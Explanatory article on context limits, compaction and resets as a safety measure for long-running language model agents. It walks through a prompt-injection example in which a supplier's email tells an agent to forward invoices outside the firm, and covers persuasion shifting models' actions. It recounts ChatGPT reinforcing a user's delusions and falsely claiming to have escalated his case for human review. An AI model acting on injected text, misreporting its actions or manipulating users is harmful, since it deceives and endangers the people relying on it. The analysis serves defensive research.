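# Context limits and memory resets as a safety measure for long-running language model agents

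## What a language model agent remembers, and what a reset removes

A language model agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out a task with many steps, such as repairing software or running an office inbox. At each step, the model reads text called its context and produces the next action. The context grows as the agent works. Anything that enters it (a mistake, an outdated fact, an instruction that an attacker has hidden in a web page) can keep affecting the agent's actions until it is removed. Developers already limit the length of contexts and replace old ones with fresh ones, mostly to save money and maintain quality. Doing so can also work as a safety measure, since it may stop manipulation, error and gradual drift from building up over a long run.

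Context limits and memory resets might work as safety measures because of where a model keeps information. Training sets the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns input into output, and ordinary use leaves them unchanged. *Context Compaction Theory* (Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats the model as a function that takes in one sequence of tokens, which are often words or parts of words, and returns another. The model keeps nothing about the session between calls, so any detail of the session it uses, even the user's name, has to be in the text it receives on that call. *Context windows*, a page of Anthropic's documentation for its Claude models, describes this text, the context, as a "working memory" separate from the training data. The context window is the largest context a model can accept.

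An agent that seems to remember on Thursday what happened on Monday does so because software sends Monday's text to the model again. This software, called the harness, assembles the context, passes it to the model and carries out the model's tool calls. A session is a run of actions that share one continuing context. Some harnesses also keep persistent memory, notes that they store outside the context and load into later sessions.

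### The agent loop

For example, an agent might look after a small firm's email from Monday to Friday. The harness starts with two texts, the standing instructions and the task. The standing instructions come from whoever set the agent up. They describe its tools (search the mailbox, open a message, send, delete) and include a rule against sending bank details outside the firm. The task comes from the office manager, who asks the agent to answer routine mail this week, file the invoices and flag anything odd.

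On Monday morning the harness sends both texts to the model, which outputs a request to list the unread mail. The harness runs the search, adds the request and the resulting list to the context, and calls the model again with the full context. The model outputs a request to open the first message, and the harness opens it and appends its text. This cycle continues through the morning.

Tirmazi and colleagues describe an agent as two nested loops. In the inner loop, the harness alternates between calling the model and running tools until the model responds without a tool call. The outer loop then waits for the next user message. One user message can trigger dozens of passes through the inner loop. Their reference case is Codex, OpenAI's open-source coding agent, and they report that Claude Code, Gemini CLI and most other popular agents share the design. In their worked example, a user asks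 Codex to fix a type error. The agent reads the file, patches it and runs the tests, and the long test output pushes the context past its limit on the third pass.

Wen, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTSYS*, write the growth of the context as an append rule. A slightly simplified form of it is:

c(k) = c(k−1) + a(k) + y(k)

Here c(k) is the context after step k, a(k) is the action the model chose along with any reasoning the harness keeps, y(k) is the result, and the plus sign means appending. New user messages are appended in the same way as results. The starting context c(0) consists of the standing instructions s, the task q and any persistent memory m.

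The rule never removes text. Suppose that on Tuesday a supplier's message includes a line telling the agent to forward all invoices to an outside address. Planting text in a document or tool result to give the agent instructions is called prompt injection. The line enters as part of some y(k), and every later call to the model includes it. The agent may ignore it on Tuesday and Wednesday and still act on it on Thursday.

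Wen and colleagues tested how much those extra chances matter by running an agent with no defence on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents use tools while attackers plant text in the data. On four-step tasks, the attack succeeded 60.53% of the time when the planted text arrived at step one, 15.38% at step two, 5.88% at step three and never at step four. On three-step tasks, the figures were 40.26%, 35% and zero. The success rate fell steeply after the first step in the four-step tasks, but only slightly until the last step in the three-step tasks, and some of the decline could come from differences between the tasks. Still, the attack succeeded less often when the text arrived later, as the append rule predicts, and these runs were very short compared with a week of email, which takes hundreds of steps.

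The model's own output also accumulates in the context. On older Claude models, Anthropic removes earlier turns' reasoning from the context (a turn is one message to the model together with its reply). On recent ones, including every Fable model and Opus from version 4.5, it keeps that reasoning by default, so a wrong conclusion from Tuesday can still be in the input on Friday.

### What a reset puts in the context's place

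A reset swaps the accumulated context for a new one:

c → s + q + C(c) + m

After a reset, the new context contains the same instructions s and task q. C(c) is what the harness carries over from the old context, which may be a summary, selected passages, or nothing. The harness also reloads the persistent memory m.

In a full reset, both C(c) and m are empty, and the agent starts over from its instructions and task. Some products offer a clean start that removes less. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a user can clear the conversation between tasks, but according to Anthropic, a session loads project instructions and automatic memory before the user types anything.

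Six interventions follow from the notation, and they change different parts of it.

| Intervention | What it changes | In the email agent |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on turns | The number of turns a session may run, and so how far k can climb | The session ends after 50 turns |
| Smaller window | The greatest length of c | The context holds about a day's mail |
| Full reset | Empties C(c) and m | Each morning starts from the instructions and the task |
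| Context isolation | Puts a restricted result in place of y(k) before it joins c | A separate context reads each message and passes back the sender, type and amount |
| Compaction | Makes C(c) shorter than c but not empty | A page of notes replaces Monday's mail |
| Deletion or expiry of persistent memory | Removes some or all of m | Notes about suppliers lapse after a week |

A cap on turns and a smaller window both limit how much text builds up, but neither determines what happens at the limit. When Microsoft capped turns on its Bing chatbot in 2023, users who reached the cap had to start a new conversation. With a window limit, the outcome depends on the software. When the input is too long, Anthropic returns an error to developers who call its models directly, while its chat apps can drop the oldest text first. Dropping the oldest text could work badly for the email agent, because an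 instruction the manager gave on Monday afternoon would disappear while Tuesday's injected line stayed.

Context isolation acts earlier, when text is about to be appended. In AGENTSYS, a main agent starts a worker for each tool call. The worker reads the raw result in its own context and returns only values that fit a set format, so the supplier's message would never enter c. Deleting persistent memory changes only what the harness loads from then on, so a note already copied into the running context stays there until a reset.

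Compaction covers the widest range, since C can be almost anything. Tirmazi and colleagues divide the methods into selection, which keeps some pieces of the old context and drops the others, and generation, which writes new text. Codex and Gemini CLI generate a summary, while Claude Code and OpenCode, another coding agent, combine selection and generation. After compaction the agent works from C(c), which becomes part of the input to the next compaction. Harnesses often store the full transcript, but going back to it for every request would be slow and expensive. Tirmazi and colleagues estimate that writing a 100,000-token summary of an 800,000-token history with Claude Fable 5 would cost $13 and take about 26 minutes. So in practice, whatever C leaves out is gone for the rest of the session unless the agent comes across it again.

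The effect of selection depends heavily on what it removes. Anthropic's *Context editing* describes one kind, which clears old tool results by rule, without summarizing them. Under the defaults Anthropic listed in May 2026, clearing began at 100,000 input tokens, kept the three most recent tool uses and left the agent's own tool calls visible. For the email agent, this would remove the supplier's message but keep the record of anything the agent had done because of it.

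### The safety claim and its two conditions

The case for resets as a safety measure rests on the claim that influence existing only in the context ends when the harness discards the context. This is close to true by definition. Suppose two runs of the email session are identical except that the supplier's message contains the injected line in only one of them. If the harness resets both runs and C(c) and m come out the same in each, the model then receives identical input in both. Its weights are also identical, so it chooses the next action with the same probabilities, and the injected line no longer affects the agent. But evidence is needed to establish how often C(c) and m actually come out the same.

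A reset clears only the agent's context. In their formal model, Wen and colleagues separate the state of the environment from the context, and tools change the environment. If the agent forwarded the invoices on Wednesday, a reset that night does not bring them back. The supplier's message is also still in the mailbox, and the agent, having lost all record of it, might well open it again.

A reset makes the agent safer only if the agent keeps the rules it needs and nothing harmful carries over in C(c) or m.

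Harmful text can survive a reset without looking like an attack. A summary might record an injected line as an open item, "invoices to go to the new address", without the context that showed it came from a stranger. Every later summary would then build on one that includes it. If the agent saved the same item to persistent memory, it could reappear in sessions weeks later. After compacting, Claude Code also re-reads up to five of the files it has read or edited in the session, according to Anthropic, so text that an attacker planted in one of them can return to the agent's context.

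A reset can remove rules that should last. The ban on sending bank details is part of s, so it returns with every reset. On Wednesday, the manager tells the agent to delete nothing until a person has checked it, but that instruction exists only in c. A full reset erases it, and a summary may omit it, as Anthropic warns of some project rules in Claude Code. Anthropic advises moving any rule that must last into the main instruction file, which amounts to moving it from c to s.

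The two conditions are in tension because the manager's rule and the supplier's instruction are both sentences in c, and a more thorough reset is more likely to remove both. However, the harness can keep track of where each passage came from, so it could carry over the manager's messages word for word and drop the mail.

### Window sizes and default compaction in late 2026

Current context windows are large enough that an agent can run for days without having to discard anything. Anthropic's documentation lists a one-million-token window for Claude Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Haiku 5.5 and several of their predecessors. Anthropic's remaining models have windows of 200,000 tokens. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists a window of 1,050,000 tokens for that model, of which at most 922,000 can be input.

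Suppose the office receives 100 messages a day, and each one, with the agent's handling of it, adds 1,500 tokens. The context grows by 150,000 tokens a day and reaches 750,000 by the end of Friday without filling the window. The line injected on Tuesday is still in the context that night, and a developer who wants it gone has to reset the context deliberately. Pricing gives developers some reason to do so, because OpenAI doubles the input rate for GPT-6 Astra once a prompt passes 272,000 tokens, which the email agent would reach on Tuesday.

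Whether compaction happens by default depends on the developer's tools. Off-the-shelf coding agents compact automatically. Claude Code does so as the context nears its limit, though the exact point depends on the model and settings. Codex uses a token threshold, which defaults to a model-specific value if the user doesn't set one, according to OpenAI's *Configuration Reference*. Tirmazi and colleagues note that Codex also displays a warning that "long threads and multiple compactions can cause the model to be less accurate".

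A developer who builds an email agent directly on the companies' models has to request compaction. According to Anthropic's *Compaction overview*, it can run on demand or automatically once the input reaches a chosen size, and both forms are in beta. OpenAI also runs compaction on its servers if the developer sets a threshold. Anthropic's *Compaction*, a May 2026 version of the documentation, gave a default threshold of 150,000 tokens and a minimum of 50,000. At the default, the email agent would compact about once a day.

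The contents of the summary are also left fairly open. In that version's default prompt, Anthropic asked the model to write down "anything that would be helpful, including the state, next steps, learnings etc." The prompt did not mention rules the user had set or text from untrusted sources, though developers could substitute their own. OpenAI returns the compacted material encrypted, and describes it as opaque and not meant for people to read. A developer who relies on it cannot search C(c) for the supplier's line or the manager's rule, and has to judge whether either survived from how the agent behaves afterwards.

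## How a long conversation changes a model's views and actions

A model's answer to a question depends on everything else in its context, so it may answer differently after a long conversation than it would have at the start. If a supplier sends the email agent ten polite messages arguing that the firm should pay a disputed invoice, the agent may be more likely to pay by the tenth, even though none of the messages contains a hidden instruction. A long file that gives only the supplier's side could have the same effect, even if nobody is arguing with the agent. The agent's own output also affects its later replies. If it guesses on Monday that the invoice is genuine, it may later treat that guess as settled.

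### When another party argues with the model

Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, measured the effects of argument and reading. They asked a model a question and recorded its answer. The model then carried out a task that filled its context, such as a debate, and they asked the question again with all of that text still in the context.

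They treat the first answer as a sample from p(y | x), the probability that the model gives answer y to question x. The second answer comes from p(y | x, c), where c is the accumulated context. A belief shift is the change between the two:

p(y | x) → p(y | x, c)

Geng and colleagues define a shift in behaviour the same way, but replace the answer y with an action a that the model takes by calling a tool. For example, a test might check whether the model picks a vegan restaurant, rather than ask whether it supports veganism. Another model, GPT-5-mini, judged which position each action implied. "Belief" here refers only to what a model outputs, and they leave open what happens inside it.

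The model's weights are the same in the first and last stages, so any systematic difference between the answers comes from the context c. A full reset would empty c and restore p(y | x). Geng and colleagues did not test a reset, but the model's first-stage answers are the ones it would give after one.

To study argument, they paired models from different families and ran each pair three times on 30 moral dilemmas and 30 safety queries, which were requests that one model accepted and the other refused. In the debates, each model took a side and could argue in any way. In the persuasion runs, one model tried for ten rounds to change the other's position using an assigned technique: facts, social norms, appeals to values, empathy or the endorsement of high-status people. The table gives the percentage of cases in which the tested model's stated view or action changed. The persuasion figures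 are for the runs that used facts.

| Model | Stated view, debate | Action, debate | Stated view, persuasion | Action, persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7 | 40.6 | 72.7 | 43.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9 | 40.0 | 27.2 | 37.8 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4 | 17.8 | 24.4 | 19.4 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4 | 23.9 | 37.8 | 25.0 |

GPT-5 changed its stated view in more than half of the debates. When Geng and colleagues asked for a rating from 0 to 100 instead, GPT-5's answers moved about 29 points away from their starting side, and Claude Sonnet 4's moved about 19. Claude's stated views were much steadier than GPT-5's, but its actions changed about as often as GPT-5's and more often than its own stated views. Someone who monitored an agent by occasionally asking for its opinion could miss much of the change.

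The technique affected the models' stated views far more than their actions. GPT-5's stated views changed in 60.8% of cases when the other model appealed to values and in 72.7% when it used facts. Its actions changed in 40% to 44% of cases, whichever technique was used.

A typical answer is probably more stable than these percentages imply, because the safety queries came from cases where the two models already disagreed. Some changes may also be noise, since each answer is a sample and a model that is close to evenly split will sometimes switch sides even without a conversation in between. A shift can also be towards caution. Geng and colleagues note that Claude often refused the safety queries, which made it more likely to convince the other model that a request was harmful. Some of GPT-5's large figure may therefore come from GPT-5 agreeing to refuse.

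### Where a cap would have to fall

Geng and colleagues also varied the length of the persuasion runs from two to ten rounds, using GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. The models' stated views changed in the early rounds and then largely levelled off, but their actions kept changing as the conversations got longer.

Geng and colleagues suggest that longer conversations give a model more opportunities to adapt its actions, but this mostly restates the finding. More helpfully, they also say that an action depends on the demands of the task and on safety constraints as well as on the model's view. The final question is directly about the disputed point, so a few arguments may be enough to change the answer. A choice between tools is less directly related to the dispute and depends on these other factors too, so it may take more one-sided text to change it. This explanation is a guess, and they say that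 the detailed mechanism remains unclear.

To keep stated views stable, a cap would have to take effect after a round or two, which is too soon for most uses. It could come later if the aim were only to limit changes in actions. About 40% of the two models' actions had changed by the tenth round, and a cap below ten rounds would have prevented some of those changes. But the experiment stopped at ten rounds, so it does not show where the effect on actions levels off, and it does not establish a number of rounds below which an agent is safe.

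How well a cap works also depends on what it counts. If the email agent's sessions end after 50 turns, the supplier can still send ten messages about one invoice. A harness could instead count the messages that one outside party sends on one subject, and hand the matter to a person after the third or fourth. That would limit repeated pressure far more strictly, without restricting the rest of the week's work.

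Starting a new session may not remove the argument from the agent's context, because email replies usually quote the messages before them. If the agent resets overnight and opens the supplier's eleventh message in the morning, that message may contain all ten earlier rounds.

### Reading one-sided material

In the reading experiments, Geng and colleagues gave the model long texts by or about political and historical figures without trying to persuade it. Half the texts leaned conservative and half leaned progressive, and each was capped at 80,000 words. The model answered 51 survey questions on issues such as gun control, abortion and single-use plastics before and after reading. They added Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 to the original four models.

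The shifts were smaller than in the debates. Grok 4 changed its stated view in 27.2% of cases, Claude Sonnet 4 in 18.4%, GPT-5 in 13.5% and GPT-OSS-120B in 6.7%. The models generally moved towards the politics of what they had read. Conservative texts had a larger effect, probably because the models' initial answers leaned progressive and so had further to move.

In a variant of the experiment, the model researched the topic on the web and chose its own material. Stated views then changed much less often, in only 1.7% of cases for GPT-5 and 10.8% for Grok 4. Geng and colleagues attribute this to research agents collecting short excerpts and summaries instead of whole books. Actions, however, changed about as often after research as after reading, in 9.9% and 10.1% of cases for GPT-5 and 24.7% and 23.3% for Grok 4. Shorter material thus seems to have made the models' stated views more stable,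 but not their actions. Compaction and context isolation also keep long texts out of the context, so they may have the same limitation. The comparison between research and reading is loose, because the two conditions also differed in who chose the texts.

As Geng and colleagues increased the reading from 5,000 tokens to 20,000 and then 80,000, the shift kept growing with conservative material. With progressive material, a shift usually appeared early or not at all. The email agent described earlier takes in about 150,000 tokens a day, so 80,000 tokens is about half a day's mail and 5,000 is three or four messages. A smaller window might therefore reduce this kind of influence, but no workable window would be small enough to rule it out. The agent does have one advantage over the models in the experiment, because its mail comes from many people who want different things.

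### Persuasion or learning

A model can be right to change its view because of what it has read. If one of the supplier's ten messages includes a signed delivery note, the agent should become more willing to pay. A reset that removed the pressure would also remove the note. The case for resets therefore depends partly on how much of the measured shift comes from evidence and how much from repetition, framing or a tendency to agree.

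Geng and colleagues studied this by editing the texts. For each survey topic, they ranked the sentences by how close they were in meaning to the topic, then either blanked out the closest ones or gave the model only those. Grok 4 changed its view in 90% of cases when given the full conservative texts, and still did so in 90% when the 200 closest sentences were blanked out. They conclude that a text's broad framing matters more than its specific information about the topic.

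However, when Grok 4 read only the 50 closest sentences from the conservative texts, its views again changed in 90% of cases, so the relevant passages were enough on their own in that condition. DeepSeek V3.1's shift on conservative texts fell from 16.7% to 6.7% when the 200 closest sentences were missing, as one would expect if it had been learning from them. But the test used only three texts on each side and ten survey topics, so each percentage rests on about 30 answers, and DeepSeek's fall amounts to three of them. Geng and colleagues also acknowledge that a sentence can be relevant to a topic without resembling it. Still, Grok 4's result with the blanked-out texts is hard to attribute entirely to learning.

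Political and moral questions have no answer key, which makes the two explanations difficult to separate. *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* (2026), the closest later work to a replication, uses yes/no questions with known answers, drawn from collections such as PubMedQA, which covers biomedical research. It subjects six models to several turns of persuasion and counts how often they reverse their answers. If a model starts with the correct answer and abandons it, the change can't reasonably be called learning. Counting reversals misses cases where a model becomes much less sure of an answer but doesn't reverse it.

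When an agent is deciding whether to pay an invoice after a long conversation, the harness could check the decision in a fresh context. It would give the model the invoice and the delivery note without the correspondence, and ask whether to pay. If the two answers match, the evidence was probably sufficient. If they differ, something else in the conversation made the difference, and a person should review the decision. This check requires one extra call to the model, and it works only where someone can say which documents count as evidence.

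### When a model relies on its own replies

A model can also go wrong in a conversation where nobody is pressuring it. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban and Hayashi, 2025) splits tasks that models normally receive in a single message into pieces. One example is a maths problem that asks when a boy called Jay will have 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and two melt every 15 minutes. In the split version, a simulated user first asks how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight, then supplies the other facts over the following turns, at most one at a time.

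The researchers ran more than 200,000 simulated conversations with 15 models and six kinds of task, including writing code, querying databases and solving maths problems. Every model did worse when a task was split across several messages instead of given in one, and performance fell by an average of 39%. The paper also reports averages of 90% for the single-message version and 65% for the split one, a relative drop of 28%, so the 39% and 28% figures presumably average over tasks and models differently.

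The fall is more striking because the split version gave models one advantage. They could make several attempts, since a conversation ended successfully as soon as they gave a correct answer. Length can hardly explain the fall, because performance dropped even in two-turn conversations. To check whether the rewording had made the tasks harder, Laban and Hayashi also put all the pieces back into one message as a list.

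Most of the loss came from unreliability, which Laban and Hayashi define as the gap between a model's best and worst runs on the same task. The best runs were only slightly worse than before. They say that models tend to fill in missing details with assumptions, offer a full solution too early, and then rely on that solution when the real details arrive. In the snowball problem, a model might work out an answer before it learns that any snowballs melt, and then patch the old answer instead of starting again.

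If that is right, removing the model's earlier replies should help. Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, tested this on the same kind of split maths problem. They kept all of the user's messages and replaced each earlier reply with a short placeholder. Accuracy only partly recovered, so the replies account for only some of the loss. In the cases that improved, the models' own output had misled them. One model had invented a detail and carried it through several turns, and another had repeated a flawed chain of reasoning until it concluded that the problem was impossible.

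Huang and colleagues then looked for the same fault in 150 real conversations, with GPT-5.2 writing the replies and Claude Haiku 4.5 checking them. They use the term "context pollution" for an error or habit that spreads from an earlier reply into a later one. It appeared in 104 of 729 replies (14.3%) and in 39.3% of the conversations. Most often, the model stuck to its earlier approach after the user had asked for something else. In one example, a user asked for code that charted data with one method and later asked for a different method. The model kept a setting from the old method, which introduced a bug.

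One experiment tested whether any long text would do the same harm. It took the 96 faulty replies in the three most common categories, replaced the model's earlier replies with unrelated text of equal length, and had the model answer again. The fault disappeared in all 96 cases. In one of them, GPT-5.2 apologized for the "unrelated garbage text" in its earlier replies, as though it had written the filler. The result is good evidence against length as the cause. It is weaker evidence about how a model treats its own words in particular, because replacing the earlier replies also removed any errors that could have spread from them. Some of the 96 faults might also have disappeared if the model had answered again with the original history.

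These results affect which parts of the context a harness should clear. Anthropic's rule for clearing old tool results keeps the agent's tool calls by default, so it would do little about a model that relies too heavily on its own output. Deleting that output as well would be risky for an agent that acts on the world, since it might pay an invoice twice if it had no record of the first payment. Huang and colleagues found a compromise for chat. Replacing each earlier reply with a one-sentence summary often gave answers as good as the full history or better, while deleting the entire history made the answers substantially worse.

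Laban and Hayashi's control condition is in effect a useful kind of reset that keeps the user's messages word for word and drops the model's replies. Some later systems apply a similar reset automatically when the model's uncertainty rises. This kind of reset suits cases like the snowball problem, where the user's messages contain everything that matters, but it would not help when the mistake comes from the user.

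### The Brooks transcripts

In May 2025, Allan Brooks, a Canadian small-business owner, had a conversation with ChatGPT in which argument, one-sided material and the model's own replies reinforced one another. *An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation* (Nolan, 2025) reports that the conversation took 300 hours over about three weeks. ChatGPT convinced Brooks that he had discovered a powerful new mathematical formula and that the world's technological infrastructure was in danger. Brooks had no history of mental illness.

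Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, obtained the transcripts with Brooks's permission and analysed their more than one million words. Adler (2025) recounts in *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* that ChatGPT also told Brooks he had found critical vulnerabilities in the internet, and that signals from his future self were evidence that he could not die. When Brooks realized what had happened and asked ChatGPT to report it to OpenAI, it said it was escalating the conversation. Hours later it said the conversation was awaiting human review. OpenAI confirmed to Adler that ChatGPT could not do any of this.

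Adler advises AI companies to use a mild form of reset, which Nolan describes as gently nudging users to cut sessions short and start new ones. The blog post *AI Craziness Mitigation Efforts* also attributes this advice to Adler. Adler's other suggestions include better use of safety classifiers, honest answers about what the product can do, and properly staffed support teams. Adler does not propose a fixed cap or a forced restart. The advice rests on one very detailed case, and the transcripts cannot show how Brooks would have responded to a nudge or what ChatGPT would have said in a new chat.

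OpenAI has acknowledged that its safety features can degrade in long chats, and it told Nolan that it now encourages breaks during long sessions. According to *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, a newspaper investigation, safety researchers had suggested prompting people to take breaks during very long sessions, but nothing came of the suggestion for months. A break gives the person time to think and perhaps talk to somebody else, but unlike starting a new chat, it leaves the model's context unchanged.

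Even a new chat might not have been a full reset for Brooks. When he complained to OpenAI, a support message explained how to adjust the memories ChatGPT had stored about him, which suggests that some of the material could have carried over into a new session. Brooks himself would also have remembered it. He eventually broke free with help from another chatbot, Google's Gemini, which had none of the earlier conversation in its context. This fits the case for fresh contexts, but Gemini was also a different model, so the episode can't show whether the fresh context or the change of model made the difference.

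### The same history in newer models

Several studies from 2026 test this more systematically by giving different models the same troubling conversation and varying how much of it they see. *"AI Psychosis" in Context* (Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues, 2026) used a 116-turn conversation between GPT-5.0 Instant and "Lee", an isolated and depressed user played by a researcher. Over about 30,000 tokens, Lee comes to believe that reality is a computer simulation. Five models answered a set of test prompts after seeing none of the conversation, the first 50 turns, or all 116. Human raters scored the answers for risk and safety.

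GPT-4o, Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 3 Pro did badly overall and tended to get worse as they saw more of the conversation. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Instant did well and intervened more strongly as they saw more of it. They often used the relationship with Lee to do so, for instance by taking responsibility for earlier missteps so that a change of tone would not feel like a betrayal. Nicholls and colleagues describe the difference as whether a model treats the earlier dialogue as "a worldview to inherit" or as "evidence to evaluate".

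That result weakens the simple case for short contexts. A reset would remove text that was making matters worse for the first group of models, but it would also remove the evidence that the second group used to detect that something was wrong. A model may mistake a single odd remark about simulations for idle philosophy, but it is much less likely to misread 116 turns of escalating conviction. The evidence is limited to five models and one invented user, however, and *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026) criticizes the study for testing so few models and for using a script that adapted to the chatbot's replies.

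Results from real conversations are less encouraging. In *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) built a test from the transcripts of 18 people who had experienced delusions and psychological harm while using chatbots. They replayed short stretches of these conversations to current models and had another model check the replies for 16 behaviours, such as endorsing a delusion. When they added 350 earlier messages to the start of each stretch, the share of replies that failed to discourage self-harm after a user had expressed suicidal thoughts rose from 30.0% to 41.1%.

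They also tested whether GPT-5.4 was only copying the bad behaviour in its earlier replies. After they accounted for how often that behaviour had already appeared, every 100 extra messages still raised the rate of delusional replies by about four percentage points and lowered the rate of discouraging harm by about four. Flattery and active help with harm showed no clear change. So a harness that removed only the worst of the earlier replies would probably not remove the whole effect. *Lost in Delusion* (2026) suggests that the effect also depends on the subject of the conversation. In delusional conversations, models that had accepted the user's premises for several turns in a row intervened less (a correlation of −0.44), but in conversations about distress alone they intervened slightly more (+0.26).

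GPT-5.2 Instant improved with context in one study, while GPT-5.4, another OpenAI model, worsened in the other. Differences in the model versions, the conversations or the scoring could explain this. Both studies are also limited because the tested model had to continue from replies that a different and often worse model had written. A newer model might have steered the conversation elsewhere by the tenth turn and never reached the state that the test put it in. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) found that safe responses became less frequent as hostile conversations went on, but it cautions that its results do not show that accumulated context is the only cause.

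The same material gives some evidence of persona drift, a gradual change in the character that a model presents. By the end of the conversation with Lee, GPT-5.0 Instant had taken the name "Anima", claimed to be developing consciousness and begun keeping a joint log of evidence for the simulation. In DelusionEval, relational behaviours, such as expressing romantic attachment to the user, grew fastest in GPT-5.4 as the context lengthened, rising by about six percentage points for every 100 extra messages. Drift can outlast a conversation if the product stores memories. *AI Craziness Mitigation Efforts* argues that memory and long conversations together make it easier for users to lead Claude away from its default role as an assistant.

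A product could try to get the benefits of both approaches by starting a fresh conversation and carrying over a short note about the user's state. A note from a model that had recognized Lee's delusion would be valuable. But if the model writing the note has already become Anima, it may record the simulation as fact, and the next session would start from that claim.

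## How context length affects instruction following

An agent can stop following a rule even if nobody argues against it and it stays in the context. For example, an office manager tells an email agent on Wednesday not to delete anything unchecked. By Friday afternoon, when the manager asks it to tidy the inbox, that instruction is about 300,000 tokens back, behind two days of mail. If the agent then starts deleting messages, experiments on instruction following point to a more specific fault than the length of the context, and a harness can often correct that fault without discarding any of the context.

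### Four quantities that grow together

A long context can mean many tokens, many turns, many rules in force at once, or a long distance between a rule and the moment when the agent needs it. All four increase during the email agent's week, so we can't tell from its mistake on Friday which of them mattered. An experimenter can vary them separately. For example, one long document adds tokens without adding turns, and repeating Wednesday's rule on Friday shortens the distance without removing any text. Adding turns can hurt performance even with very few tokens, as it did in Laban and Hayashi's split tasks in conversations of only two turns.

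Tasks often get harder as context grows. In *ProgramDistill* (2026), coding agents restored web applications by making repairs that depended on one another. The average score fell from 83.4% at a dependency depth of one to 23.1% at a depth of eight. The median prompt also grew from 47,500 to 107,500 tokens, but most of that growth came by depth four, and scores kept falling afterwards. Deeper tasks also scored lower among runs with similar prompt sizes, so task difficulty explained much of the apparent effect of long context.

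In *ComplexIF*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of the number of rules from the effects of the number of turns and how far back a rule appeared. They gave 14 models 1,245 conversations with four to ten user turns and one to three formatting rules, and a program checked whether the last reply satisfied every rule. Models passed 33.4% of tasks with one rule, 20.5% with two and 12.5% with three. The chance of satisfying any particular rule hardly changed as rules were added, so pass rates fell mainly because each extra rule was another chance to fail. The number of turns had no detectable effect, and models followed rules from the opening message as often as rules from just before the end.

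The pass rates are low because the rules are very strict, such as requiring a keyword at an exact word position. On a second set of tasks, with requirements about matters such as persona and scope, models satisfied 90.6% of the individual requirements. The finding about turns is also limited, because each tested model wrote only the final reply. GPT-5.4 or Claude Opus 4.6 had written the earlier replies, so the tested model never had to build on its own mistakes. Ten turns is also a short session for an agent.

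Eliav (2026), in *Prompt Design at Scale*, tested how the number of rules affects compliance without any conversation. Five models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, wrote short essays under 10 to 160 simultaneous rules, most of which named a word to include or avoid. With 10 rules, 58.8% to 93.8% of essays followed every rule, depending on the model. With 40 rules, 9.4% to 31.2% did. With 80 rules, Gemini Flash produced three perfect essays in 160, the smaller Qwen model produced one in 160, and the other three models produced none. With 120 rules, no model produced a perfect essay.

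A model can follow most of a long list of rules and still break at least one almost every time, so this collapse is less dramatic than it sounds. If a model followed each of the 80 rules 95% of the time, independently of the others, it would satisfy all 80 in fewer than 2% of essays. Kutomanov (2026), in *Instruction Capacity*, instead scored each rule separately, using instructions to replace one word with another in meaningless text. GPT-4o mini, a small, old model, could handle about 37 or 38 such rules while making 95% of the replacements correctly.

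An office agent with a dozen rules is well inside these limits. Its risk comes more from the length of the week.

### Fifty turns under the same rules

In *SEQUOR*, Canaverde, Alves and colleagues (2026) ran the fullest test of long conversations. They extracted rules from real chatbot conversations and kept 1,446 that fit most tasks (as a limit of 100 words per answer does), that models don't satisfy by default and that automated judges can score consistently. They then simulated 200 users, each with 50 questions about everyday activities, and introduced the rules in five ways, two of which had a faster and a slower version. This made 1,400 conversations of 50 turns each.

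The study tested ten open-weight models and Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. A turn counted as a success only if the reply satisfied every rule in force at that point. The table shows how far accuracy fell between the first turn and the last.

| Condition | How the rules arrived | Average of 11 models | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, the best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single | One rule in the first turn | 26% | Up to 12% |
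| Tuples | Three rules in the first turn | 38% | 25% |
| Add | One rule at first, then another every 5 or 10 turns, up to three | 63% | 40% |
| Replace | One rule, swapped for a new one every 5 or 10 turns | Recovered at each swap | Up to 12% |
| Everything | A random mixture of adding and replacing | 27% | 9% |

Accuracy fell sharply in the Add condition partly because the model had one rule to follow on the first turn and three on the last. But it also dropped below accuracy in Tuples as soon as the third rule was added, when both conditions had three rules in force. The rules in Add were on average more recent, so distance can't explain the difference. Canaverde and colleagues suggest that models have trouble retaining earlier rules or combining them with later ones. The email agent also receives its instructions one at a time, over several days.

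In the Replace condition, average accuracy returned to its first-turn level each time a new rule replaced the old one, even at turn 41, when the context already held 40 turns of conversation. If length were the main problem, accuracy should not have recovered. The result is good evidence that a rule works better when it is recent, which suggests that a harness could make an old rule effective again by restating it.

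The experiment is only indirect evidence for discarding context, because Canaverde and colleagues never emptied a context. After a swap, however, accuracy often declined faster than it had after the first turn, so the older conversation may still have been lowering accuracy. It is plausible but untested that replies following the previous rule could act as examples of the wrong behaviour, which a reset would remove. The experiment also did not directly test restating a rule, since each swap introduced a different one.

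Two features of the method could distort the numbers. When a conversation outgrew a model's window, the software dropped the oldest text, which in the Single and Tuples conditions included the rules themselves. This can't explain the decline in the Everything condition, where accuracy still fell by 27% even though every active rule had appeared within the previous 15 turns. The automated judge also marked 11.5% of compliant answers as violations when the researchers tested it. This lowers the scores overall, but it probably doesn't cause the decline, because the judge scored each turn separately.

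### From one turn to a whole session

Small differences in per-turn accuracy matter a great deal over a long session. If an agent obeys a rule with probability p on each turn, and the turns are independent, the chance of a 50-turn session with no violations is p^50. That chance is 61% when per-turn accuracy is 99%, 36% when it is 98%, and 8% when it is 95%.

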